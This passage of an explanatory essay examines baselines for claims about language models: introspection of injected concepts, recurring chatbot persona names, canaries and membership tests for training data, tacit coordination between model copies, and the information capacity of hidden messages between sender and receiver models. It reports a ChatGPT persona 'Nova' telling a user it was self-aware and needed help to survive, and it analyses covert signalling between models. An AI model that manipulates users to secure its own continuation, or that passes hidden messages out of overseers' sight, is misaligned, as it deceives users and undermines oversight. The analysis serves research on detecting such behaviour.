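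Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of an injection can persist in the cache without the model recognizing them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a raised tendency to say "love" would not help the model choose the right digit from a shuffled list. That rules out the simplest kind of steering, but if something related to love is still active, the model may pick the number beside "love" because that option seems to fit best, without registering that anyone has tampered with its activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the answers carry information about the injected concept.

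One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the injection and change the question. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed a plain grey image to six models that process both images and text, injected one of 150 concepts, and asked about injected thoughts. In a control, they made the same injection but asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind.

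| Model | Named the concept when asked about injected thoughts | Named it as the first word that came to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.7% | 21.3% |

Gemma named the injected concept far more often when asked to look for it than in the control, which asked for the first word that comes to mind. Steering alone does not easily explain this difference. Gemma also gave only three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. Part of the difference could come from the control prompt, because models tend to give certain words in response to such requests. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, gave "Space" a probability of 41% on a similar prompt in Lederman and Mahowald's tests. The three Qwen models named the concept more often in the control than when asked about thoughts, so their correct answers are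 not evidence that they recognised it.

Gemma's success also depended on the image and the wording of the prompt. By a slightly looser standard of matching, Gemma correctly reported the concept as a thought in 34.7% of trials, but this fell to 2.7% when the image showed an unrelated object. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported injected thoughts for 93% of pictures, usually naming something it associated with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple.

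These results support the limited claim that an injection can leave information about its content that affects later answers. In at least one model, the answers reflect that information much better when the model is asked about injected thoughts than when it is asked to name any word. The results do not establish that the model recognizes the concept as something added to its activations.

### What makes a model say yes

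In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. They split its activations into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognizable topic or function. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Hundreds of thousands of others, called evidence carriers, respond to disturbances in particular directions and reduce the gates' activity. Injections of bread and of granite can therefore act through different carriers but weaken the same default "No".

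When Macar and colleagues switched off the leading gates' response to the injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They tested naming separately by starting the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. Naming fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, and depended mostly on later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing an injection and naming its content are largely separate processes.

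The mechanism also makes a simple bias towards "yes" less plausible. If detection depended on a single direction in the activations, a vector and its opposite could not both trigger it. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model detected both injections.

Training strongly affects how readily a model reports an injected thought. The base version of Gemma reported one in 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one, so its reports did not indicate whether a thought had been injected. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning did not fix this, but preference training cut false alarms to about zero while preserving some real detections. Training a model not to make unusual claims may also keep it from reporting injections it detects. Removing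 a direction associated with refusals raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also led to false alarms in 7.3% of control trials.

Other models do tend to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, injections raised the model's preference for "yes" just as much on factual questions whose correct answer was no. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, in 29% of trials at one setting, an injected Qwen3-235B said it could feel that it had hands. At many layers, it was about as likely to report an injection in another model, whose state it could not know, as in itself. At the settings where these rates were lower, though, it reported its own injections more often than it agreed with the false claims.

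If a test asks where the injection occurred, a model cannot do well by always saying yes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models which of ten positions in the text had received an injection. The researchers first selected sets of positions among which the models had no strong preference without an injection, so that a habit of choosing one position would not be mistaken for detection. All three models did better than the 10% expected from guessing.

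Even a correct detection may show only that the model noticed something odd. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections. Even when the answer options included manipulation through the prompt, the models could not reliably tell the two apart. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a strange prompt also changes a model's activations, so the model may detect a real change but mistake its source.

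The evidence that some models can detect a change in their activations is fairly strong, provided that researchers use the same model and wording to measure false alarms and how often the model says yes to comparable false claims. The evidence that these models know the change came from an injection is weaker. Correct naming of what was injected adds little support to either claim unless the model gives that name much more often after that injection than after others, and more often than steering alone would produce.

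## Tests of memory across conversations and of training data

Voss compiled the lists of character names in *AI names* because Claude kept suggesting the surname "Voss" for characters. Voss at first thought Claude somehow had access to the user's name, but a web search showed that other people often got "Voss" too. When Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a spaceship pilot 100 times, 40 of the pilots had that surname.

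At that 40% rate, anyone who asks for five pilots has a 92% chance of seeing at least one Voss (1 − 0.6⁵). A user called Smith would see the name just as often but would not find it significant. The rate also depends on the character. The surname came up 10 times in 100 for "the protagonist" and never for a software developer, so a user called Voss who tried different characters might think that Claude had access to the user's name only some of the time.

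If Claude had access to the name, "Voss" should appear more often in that user's account than in other people's accounts, given the same prompt. Without that comparison, the coincidence is weak evidence of access, because "Voss" is a common choice of name for a spaceship pilot.

### Chatbots that name themselves

People tend to read more into a name when a chatbot chooses it for itself. *Going Nova* reproduces Tyler Alterman's account of a relative, "Bob", whose ChatGPT conversation began to claim that it was "Nova", a self-aware AI that needed Bob's help to survive. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* treats the case as an early example of a wave of such personas in 2025. The researcher David Dalrymple called the name "definitely not a coincidence" and described this Nova as "another instantiation of the same attractor in mind-space". Some people go further and take the repeated names as evidence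 of a shared identity, according to TechRadar's *Why do so many AI chatbots call themselves Nova?*

Dalrymple is right that the name was not luck, but explaining it does not require memory or a lasting entity. When TechRadar's journalist asked the free version of ChatGPT what it would like to be called, it chose Nova on the first try. On the journalist's paid account, which held earlier conversations, ChatGPT chose Sol. Gemini and Grok preferred to keep their own names, but when pressed they chose Atlas and Hitch. Claude also declined, and gave "Nova" as an example of the kind of name it would avoid.

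One try per chatbot can't show how often each name comes up. It also can't show that the paid account's history caused the change from Nova to Sol. The two accounts may have used different models, and the same account might have given a different name on a second try. But if an account without a history produces "Nova", the name alone is not evidence that an account has a history.

In Bob's case, the user's own words also helped sustain the persona. Alterman noticed that addressing the chatbot as "Nova" brought the persona out. It disappeared when Alterman asked how ChatGPT generates personas, and came back when Bob got upset. A user who opens a new conversation with "Nova, are you there?" supplies the identity that the reply then seems to confirm.

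One case looks harder to explain. In the forum post *Emergence in GPT-4o*, a user called Jules describes a friend in another country whose chatbot had a persona named Lyra. Jules showed an excerpt from the friend's conversation to a different persona, Ren, and asked whether it recognised the tone. Ren replied, "That's me talking to you." Jules then asked what feminine name Ren would choose, and it chose Lyra. Jules acknowledges that this could be a coincidence but suggests "identity resonance" between the two personas.

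Jules states that memory was off and that Ren had no access to the other user's dialogue, but Jules had just pasted in part of it. Even if the excerpt did not contain the name, its style and subject could have made "Lyra" more likely. Ren's claim to recognise the tone also had no control, such as showing Ren a similar passage by a human writer and asking the same question. If Ren claimed that passage too, its recognition of the first would be weak evidence. A model's report of an injected thought is weak evidence for the same reason if the model also reports one when nothing was injected.

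Nobody in the discussion measured how often ChatGPT picks "Lyra". In *I Tricked GPT into choosing it's own name*, another user reports getting the same name, with the explanation that Lyra is a small constellation. Users in *Chatgpt 4o chose its own name* report Luma, Lumina, Amaranth, Avi and Seren Vale, so Lyra may well be uncommon. But even an uncommon name will match for someone if enough people compare. As an invented example, suppose ChatGPT picks Lyra 2% of the time and 50 people each have a friend whose chatbot is named Lyra. The chance that at least one of the 50 also gets Lyra is 64%, and those who get a different name have no reason to post about it.

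*I Tricked GPT into choosing it's own name* describes a test from a second account. After ChatGPT had named itself "Neuron", the user's girlfriend greeted it by that name from her own account. It answered warmly and used her first name, which the user took as proof that it recognised "Neuron" outside the original account. But she had typed "Neuron" herself, and a chatbot will usually go along with a friendly greeting. Greeting it as "Basil", a name it had never chosen, would show how much of the apparent recognition comes from the greeting.

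### How information does carry over

The girlfriend's first name, which was not in her greeting, may have come from her account. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT can remember a name a user provides, and may also use the account name when it has permission to refer to past chats. This describes the current feature, which may have worked differently at the time of the post.

An observer can test the ordinary routes one at a time:

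| Route | What it can supply | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The user's wording | A name, a tone or a hint | Have someone else send the same message from an account with no history |
| Saved memories and past chats | Earlier answers and personal details | Compare a regular chat with the same chat when memory is off |
| Custom instructions | Standing requests about names or style | Clear them and leave everything else unchanged |
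| Account details | The user's name | Use an account under a different name |
| Files and connected apps | Names in documents or email | Remove the files and disconnect the apps |
| Stored answers | An exact copy of an earlier reply | Look for unusually fast replies, or add a random number to each prompt |

The random number in the last check would stop software from treating two requests as identical, but it also changes the prompt, so the baseline prompts need random numbers too.

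A ChatGPT user can switch off several routes at once by starting a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes two versions. A "Personalized" chat can use memory, custom instructions and plugins, while an "Unpersonalized" one uses none of them. The user has to choose before sending the first message. An observer who overlooks this choice could think the model recalled something with memory off when it had used an ordinary saved memory. Even with personalization off, OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations for safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations.

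Deleting the earlier chat is a weaker check. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately, so a memory can outlast the chat it came from, and OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to take effect. The list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply may also be incomplete, so a past chat may have influenced the reply even if it isn't listed.

If "Nova" appears equally often in regular and unpersonalized chats, the comparison gives no evidence that memory contributes to it. If it appears much more often in regular chats, the observer can restore the personalization routes one at a time to find the cause. A failure to recall something is harder to interpret, because ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response.

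A change of model can also look like a loss of memory. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked nine Claude models for biographies of fictional experts, with 30 prompts for each model. Claude Sonnet 4 used the name Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its replies, and Sonnet 4.5 in about 6%. A user who knew "Elena" from the older model might think the newer one had forgotten her, though neither model had any record of her.

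"Elena" also tends to appear with a particular second name, like the linked names that 404 Media reported for Gemini, so seeing both characters again does not count as two independent matches. When Brzozowski and Chung asked for pairs of characters, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appeared together in 23% of Sonnet 4's replies, only slightly more than the 18% expected from how often each name appeared overall. Across all nine models, though, the pair appeared about 26 times, roughly twice as often as the names' individual rates predict.

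### Matches with existing texts

A model's answer can also match something outside the conversation, such as a published story, and people may take the match as a sign that the model trained on that story. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". A writer with an unpublished story of that title could easily see the model produce the same title and suspect that Anthropic had obtained the manuscript.

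How often a model gives an answer is also a poor guide to how often that answer appears in its training data. Hamilton and Mimno examined the public training data of OLMo 3, a version of which was among the four models they tested. IFLScience reported that 11 words, such as "Elara", recurred in the generated stories. Only 3.9% of the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of OLMo 3's training contained any of these words.

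Finding a name on the web may not show that a model remembered a real person. Brzozowski and Chung found a website about volcanoes that introduces Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen as its experts. A user who gets these names from Claude and then finds the website might conclude that Claude remembers two real volcanologists. Brzozowski and Chung found no trace of such people outside AI-generated content, so the names on the site probably came from a model too.

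### Planting a secret in the training data

Developers can test for memorised text with a canary, a random string that they add to the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Secret Sharer* that the string has to be random because a good model of English will assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. A model may therefore complete a predictable sentence without having memorised it, because it has learned English from other sentences.

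Suppose a developer adds the sentence "The code is" followed by a code drawn at random from 1,024 possibilities. After training, the developer calculates the probability that the model gives to each of the 1,024 versions and ranks them from most to least probable. The 1,023 codes that the developer did not plant show how probable a similar code would be without memorisation. If R is the set of possible codes, the canary's exposure in bits is

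exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank.

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 |
| 8 | 7 bits | 1 in 128 |
| 64 | 4 bits | 1 in 16 |
| 512 | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |

The last column follows from drawing the planted code at random. If the model memorised nothing, the code is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance of an exposure of at least e bits is at most 2^−e. As with the randomly generated four-digit strings, this holds even if the model gives some codes much higher probability than others.

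A small positive exposure is normal even without memorisation. Half of all canaries will have an exposure of at least 1 bit by chance, and the average is about 1.44 bits when the set of possible codes is large. A developer who plants 100 canaries and reports an average of 1.4 bits has therefore found no sign of memorisation.

Carlini and colleagues added "The random number is 281265017" to about 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. Out of a billion possible numbers, the model gave the planted one the highest probability, which corresponds to the maximum exposure of about 30 bits. The planted number was about 15 times as probable as the second most probable number, 281265117, which differs by one digit. The other leading candidates were also close variants of the planted number, as expected if the model had partly learned its digits.

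Yet the model might not have written this number when asked for one. After "The random number is", its most probable next digit was 0, while the canary starts with 2, so a test based only on the model's answers could miss the memory. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure to test for memory of secret codes added during fine-tuning, because comparing probabilities can reveal a slight effect even when the model never writes the code. The paper separately measures whether the model can reproduce the code.

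Exposure values are hard to compare between tests with different numbers of candidates. An exposure of 10 bits puts a code first among 1,024 candidates but only about 977,000th among a billion. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in email, by planting random phrases in its training data. Even a phrase inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10 bits. This clearly indicates memorisation, but too many other phrases ranked higher for their extraction method to recover the planted one.

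Ranking every candidate is often impractical, so a developer can compare the canary with a random sample and estimate its exposure from the share of samples that are at least as probable. This works poorly for strongly memorised strings. If none of 1,000 sampled candidates is at least as probable as the canary, the true share could still be about 0.3%, so the sample shows only that the exposure is at least about 8 bits. Carlini and colleagues estimated higher exposures by fitting a curve to the sampled scores, so the result depends on how well the curve describes the extreme cases.

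### A model that never saw the text

Another way to allow for predictable text is to compare the trained model with a reference model that did not see it. Ideally, the developer trains the reference model in exactly the same way but leaves out the text in question. For a completion x, the difference in bits is

D(x) = log₂ P_trained(x) − log₂ P_reference(x).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained model completes "Mary had a little" with "lamb" 95% of the time and the reference model does so 94% of the time. The difference in log probability is about 0.02 bits. If the trained model completes "The code is" with the planted code 2% of the time and the reference model does so 0.01% of the time, the difference is 7.6 bits. The code is therefore much better evidence of memorisation than the rhyme, even though the trained model completes the rhyme correctly far more often.

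A reference model is also useful when the random draw produces an obvious code such as 1234. The trained model might rank that code first without having memorised it, but the reference model would then rank it near the top too.

The comparison becomes less reliable if the two models differ in other ways. A newer or larger model may assign a passage a higher probability because it predicts English better, or because it trained on reviews and quotations of the passage. Removing the passage from the reference model's training data but keeping the reviews would separate these explanations, but outsiders usually can't train a second copy of a commercial model.

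### Membership tests that work without the model

When developers do not disclose their training data, outsiders have to infer it from the finished model. A membership test uses the model's response to a text, such as the probability it gives to each word, to judge whether the text was in the training data. Researchers score these tests on texts that the model trained on (members) and texts that it did not (non-members). If the two groups differ in some other way, a test can score well without detecting any memory.

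Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, looked for such differences in eight published collections. They built simple "blind" classifiers that used only the texts, without querying the model, and these beat the best published result on all eight. The table gives the share of members each method found while wrongly flagging the stated share of non-members.

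| Collection | Non-members wrongly flagged | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI image captions | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers from adjacent months | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. Das and colleagues identified 52.3% of the members by checking whether the latest date in the text was before 2023. The classifier in the table used all the words and did better.

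Some researchers tried to match the two groups more carefully, but subtler clues remained. For the Gutenberg collection, they chose both groups from books first published in the same period, but the website had added the non-members later, after changing the ending of some links from ".htm" to ".html". In LAION-MI, software had translated the non-members' captions into English, so they lacked some unusual characters that remained in the members' captions.

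The two methods differ very little on the scientific papers. Even there, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a label used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations provide no information about what the models leak. The blind classifiers do have an advantage over a test that only sets a threshold on the model's probabilities, because the classifiers learn from labelled examples in the same collection. A published test might also detect some real memory, not just the dates. But its score can't establish this, because a method with no access to the model can score as well.

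The problem matters most when someone uses such a test in a dispute. Suppose an author wants to know whether a company trained a model on a novel from 2015. A test that has in effect learned to recognise older writing will flag this novel and most others from 2015, whether or not the company used them. The test's high score on WikiMIA would make the result look reliable.

Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers randomly split a collection of texts into a training set and a held-out set. The Pile, a public text collection, has an official held-out set, and two newer collections, DataComp and DataComp-LM, include models trained on random samples of larger pools. If the developers filtered the training set after the split, researchers have to apply the same filter to the held-out set. A blind classifier should do no better than guessing on such a split, so a test that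 does better must be using information from the model.

An author can get similar protection by writing 128 versions of a sentence that differ only in a random code, publishing one chosen at random, and keeping the other 127 private. A later model that had not trained on the published version would have a 1 in 128 chance of giving it the highest probability. The author would need access to the model's probabilities. A low rank would not show that the company left the text out, because the model might not memorise a sentence it saw only once.

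## Agreement and hidden messages between models

Two copies of a model may give the same answer in separate conversations because they share a habit, or because each worked out what the other would probably say. Either kind of match can look like an agreement or a signal between the copies, so an observer can test for communication only after measuring how often matches occur without it.

### Focal points

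People can often make the same choice without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes asking people to write any positive number, with a prize if they all wrote the same one. Two-fifths of them wrote 1. Two people drawn at random from a large group like this would both write 1 about 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

An answer like this is a focal point, an option that people converge on because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it too. People converge more easily on a unique option. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to choose a meeting place. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

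Some people might have written 1 even if Schelling had simply asked for a number, so the popularity of 1 does not by itself show that they were thinking about each other. To find out, a researcher has to ask both "pick a number" and "pick the number that another person will pick", and compare how often the answers match for each.

### Picking and coordinating

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They gave language models each question with three instructions. Under "pick", the model chooses any option. Under "guess", it predicts a partner's choice, and under "coordinate", both players are rewarded if they choose the same option. Each model answered every question 90 times under each instruction, 30 times for each of three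 random orders of the options.

Their score is the share of matching pairs multiplied by the number of options. Evenly spread choices score about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table gives averages over the 14 questions from each city. The Llama row combines three models with 70 billion parameters and the Qwen row combines two with 72 billion.

| Questions and players | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
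|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam, Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham, Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham, Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People started from nearly random picks and improved by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham when they tried to coordinate. The models improved by only 8% to 13%, so most of their agreement was already present when they weren't trying to coordinate. The last column alone therefore doesn't show that models are about as good as people at anticipating a partner.

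One of the Nottingham questions offers a choice between winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy and nothing. With five options, dividing the score by 5 gives the match rate. People matched 29% of the time when picking and 87% when coordinating, because they settled on money. The models matched 56% of the time when picking and 54% when coordinating. They already tended to choose the same option, and the instruction to coordinate did not make them match more often.

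The order of the options can also produce agreement. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B often chose the first option when allowed to reason at length. If a model always did this, and the three orders began with different options, it would score about 1.6 on a five-option question, because a third of the pairs would share an order and therefore match. If each copy saw a fresh random order, two copies would match only 20% of the time, for a score of 1. A test of coordination should therefore shuffle the options separately for every copy.

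Models and people also differ in which options stand out to them. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, while many models chose 1979, the only prime number. When the researchers combined people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the coordination score was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. When asked to choose as someone from the city would, the models scored higher, and on a question about times of the week they nearly always chose Saturday night, as people did. More reasoning did not reliably raise the models' scores.

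Players can also coordinate by following a simple rule. In another game, two players separately assign discs on a board to one player or the other, and both lose points for every disc on which they disagree. Two people earned a combined 51.5 points on average. Replacing one of them with GPT-oss raised this to 60.8, but a program that had no model of its partner and gave every disc to the nearest player did better, with 65.6.

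### When the reward is for differing

A change of wording can shift a model's answers for no obvious reason, as Janowicz and colleagues found when they moved the word "please". A higher match rate under "coordinate" could therefore be a side effect of the new wording. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* by adding a third version that rewards players for giving different answers. If players answered from habit alone, they would match at the same rate in all three versions. Players who take the reward into account should match more often than usual when rewarded for matching and less often when rewarded for differing.

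In one study, people and 16 language models answered open-ended questions, such as naming a letter or a city. With no reward for matching or differing, each model agreed with a copy of itself substantially more often than people agreed with each other. Rewards shifted both groups in the expected directions. When matching was rewarded, the models agreed with their copies 72% of the time and people agreed with each other 31% of the time. When differing was rewarded, the models still agreed in 27% of pairs, compared with 4% for people.

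The models' written reasoning often described the right strategy, such as looking for an obscure answer. But copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way can find the same one, just as models asked for an unusual fruit tend to choose durian. Telling a model to list many valid answers and then choose one at random reduced the agreement. Raising the temperature also reduced it, but made the models worse at matching when they were supposed to.

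These results suggest that reasoning about the reward plays some role, but they do not show that a model imagines its partner's thoughts. Telling the models whether they faced an identical copy or another person changed what they wrote about their partner but had little effect on how often they agreed. A model could have learned to give a famous answer when asked to coordinate and an odd one when asked to differ. Pairs of different models agreed less often than identical copies in all three versions, and pairs with similar habits agreed more often whatever the reward.

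The comparison also fails if the habit is too strong. Copies asked to name a tree already match in about 90% of pairs, which leaves little room to improve. The earlier three-city model is more useful because its copies match 46% of the time when each just picks a city, but could reach 100% by deliberately choosing Tokyo.

The lower limit on agreement is firmer. Independent copies with the same prompt and settings must match at least 1/K of the time on average when there are K options, or half the time for a coin flip. If two copies gave opposite answers in 90 of 100 flips, neither habit nor private reasoning could easily explain it. Something must have connected the copies or distinguished them, such as a message, a shared list or a prompt that calls one of them "player A".

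### Testing 5,460 pairs of models

Two models might share answers that the rest do not, even if no messages pass between them. Parikh's three tests for such pairs flagged 259, 515 and then none. The 105 models form 105 × 104 / 2 = 5,460 pairs, so the usual 5% threshold would flag about 273 of them by chance.

Parikh therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the pairs it flags. For each pair, a p-value gives the probability of at least as much agreement if nothing special linked the two models. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last position i at which

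p_i ≤ 0.05 × i / 5,460.

It flags every pair up to that position. This accounts for the number of comparisons, but it does not correct a p-value calculated from a wrong assumption about what unlinked models would do.

The first test did not account for how often each model avoids the most common answer, which varies widely between models. Phi-4 avoids it in 73% of its answers and Mistral Nemo in 55%, so if they do so independently, both will avoid it about 40% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 avoid it 21% and 32% of the time, so by the same calculation both will avoid it about 7% of the time. Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo therefore have six times as many chances to share an unusual answer as the two Claude models, whether or not they have anything else in common.

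The second test allowed for models avoiding the most common answer. Many of the strongest pairs it flagged were related models, such as Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, but models also differ in how common their alternatives are. When Opus 4.5 avoids the most common answer, 82% of its different alternatives are the second or third most common in the census. For Phi-4 the figure is 18%. Two models that both tend to choose the second most common answer will often match, and two that both choose much less common answers have more chances to share a rare one. If a test assumes that all models choose equally common alternatives, these tendencies will look like a special link between two models.

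The third test allowed for both tendencies, but it had so little power that it would probably have missed a real link. If only one pair in the census were truly alike, its p-value would have to be below 0.05 / 5,460, or about 1 in 109,000, to count as significant.

Suppose chance predicts an average of two shared rare answers for a pair, and a real link doubles this to four (both numbers are invented). If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare events usually do, the pair would need at least 11 shared answers to pass. A pair with an average of four would reach 11 only about 0.3% of the time. Over a hundred such pairs, though, the expected total would be 200 without the link and 400 with it, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance.

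Parikh pooled the pairs in this way, by developer family. For models A and B, the score s(A, B) adds up over the categories how often the two give the same answer other than the favourite, with each match weighted by the answer's surprisal. The test then takes

D = average s within families − average s between families.

The score of 6.01 given earlier compares with 2.66 expected from the general tendencies, so the tendencies explain less than half of the family resemblance. To get the expected figure, Parikh kept each answer at its level of popularity (the favourite, second or third place, or lower) and redrew the word within that level 1,000 times. The scores from these draws varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.04.

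The excess of 3.35 is clear across the whole census but small for any one pair, which is why the pairwise test missed it. Two models could gain about that much if, in one of the 96 categories, they always agreed on one extra answer that makes up 10% of all answers there.

A second measure supports the same conclusion. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the census, 56 were most similar to a relative, compared with 43 expected. No model had access to another's answers, so communication can't explain the resemblance. It could come from shared training data, shared base models or training on a relative's output, and the test does not distinguish between them.

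### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

Exact matching works for single words, but two stories or metaphors can express the same idea in different words. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared whole replies with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. If u and v are the lists for two replies, their similarity is

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / √(Σ_i u_i² × Σ_i v_i²).

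The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

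Comparing 0.8 with the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by randomly paired replies exaggerates how unusual it is, because random pairs can answer unrelated requests. One pair might contain an introduction to a fictional religion and an explanation of what extra oxygen would do to the atmosphere. Any two sensible replies to the same request will be more alike than that. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, "not a matched baseline".

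For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of replies to the same request that express different ideas. For example, one reply might call time a river and another might call it a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways. A program grouped the replies by their embeddings, and Claude Fable 5 separately labeled the idea in each reply from the text alone.

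| | Grouped by embedding | Labelled by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Requests examined | 50 | 15 |
| Median similarity of different ideas | 0.723 | 0.703 |
| Different-idea pairs above 0.8 | 32% | 20% |
| Share above 0.8 reported by Jiang and colleagues | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Excess | 1.9 times | 3.1 times |

A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two replies share an idea. The twofold to threefold excess suggests that some real repetition remains, though the comparison is less precise than the ratios make it look. The 61.2% figure comes from replies by the same model, sampled with a method meant to increase variety, so it mainly reflects repetition within one model. It is also unclear what the figure measures, because Jiang and colleagues describe it as a share of pairs but set up the measurement to average the similarities for each request.

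The two groups disagree less about the metaphors for time than their conclusions suggest. Jiang and colleagues plotted the replies in two dimensions and saw two main regions, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 replies that the original researchers had shared and found a river in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. The replies therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, which undermines the description of two main clusters but confirms that the replies were concentrated. Two replies drawn at random would both mention a river about 81% of the time.

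Another of Jiang and colleagues' statistics shows how hard a count is to interpret without a null distribution. For each request, they took the 50 most similar of 1,250 replies and found that these came from about eight different models. Replies that were completely distinct between models would give one. If replies carried no trace of which model wrote them, 50 random draws would include on average

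25 × [1 − C(1200, 50) / C(1250, 50)] ≈ 21.9 models,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Eight lies between the two extremes, and nobody has measured what 25 truly varied writers would produce.

The models repeat a few ideas, but the evidence does not yet show whether they do so more than people given the same requests. People might repeat some of the same ideas, since "time is a river" is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online participants but did not use it, because they suspected that a language model had written most of the replies.

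### How much an answer can carry

None of these experiments gave one model any information about another's answer. To test for a hidden message, a researcher can draw a secret at random, give it to one model (the sender), and see whether the sender's text reveals anything about it to another (the receiver). Mutual information, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used to study injected concepts, measures this in bits. If X is the secret and A is the sender's answer, it can also be written as

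I(X; A) = H(A) − H(A | X).

Here H(A) is the entropy of the sender's answers, and H(A | X) is the entropy that remains once someone knows the secret.

The remaining entropy can't be negative, so an answer can't carry more information than its own entropy. In the earlier example of a model that says "oak" 95% of the time and otherwise names one of fifty other trees, the entropy is about 0.57 bits. An evenly balanced yes-or-no secret takes 1 bit, so the model's answer can't convey even that reliably. For "Pick a word", the counts in Parikh's census imply an entropy between about 3.2 and 4.5 bits, but that figure pools all the models, and most individual models will have less.

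Predictable answers therefore produce many accidental matches but can carry little hidden information. A sender could hide more by varying its answers, but it would then say "oak" less often than usual, and an observer who had measured its normal answers could notice. Whole paragraphs have far more entropy than single words, so the limit rules out very little when models exchange them.

A receiver also has to do better than a guesser that never saw the text. If the sender chooses its own secret city and picks Tokyo 60% of the time, a receiver that always guesses Tokyo will be right 60% of the time without using the text. Drawing the secret at random from K equally likely options, as with the four-digit strings, limits the guesser's average accuracy to 1/K. Apart from the text, the guesser should have the same information as the receiver, including the topic and which model is sending.

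Accuracy somewhat above chance can correspond to very little information. If a receiver is right with probability a, and its wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other options, the information is

log₂ K + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ [(1 − a) / (K − 1)].

With four secrets, a receiver that is right 40% of the time instead of 25% gets only about 0.08 bits of information per trial. Small samples can inflate estimates of this information. If the guesses are unrelated to the secrets, an estimate made directly from the counts will be too high by roughly (K − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits on average, where K is the number of secrets and N is the number of trials. With four secrets and 100 trials, that is 0.065 bits, almost as much as this receiver gets. Recomputing the estimate after shuffling which secret goes with which guess shows how large an estimate chance alone can produce.

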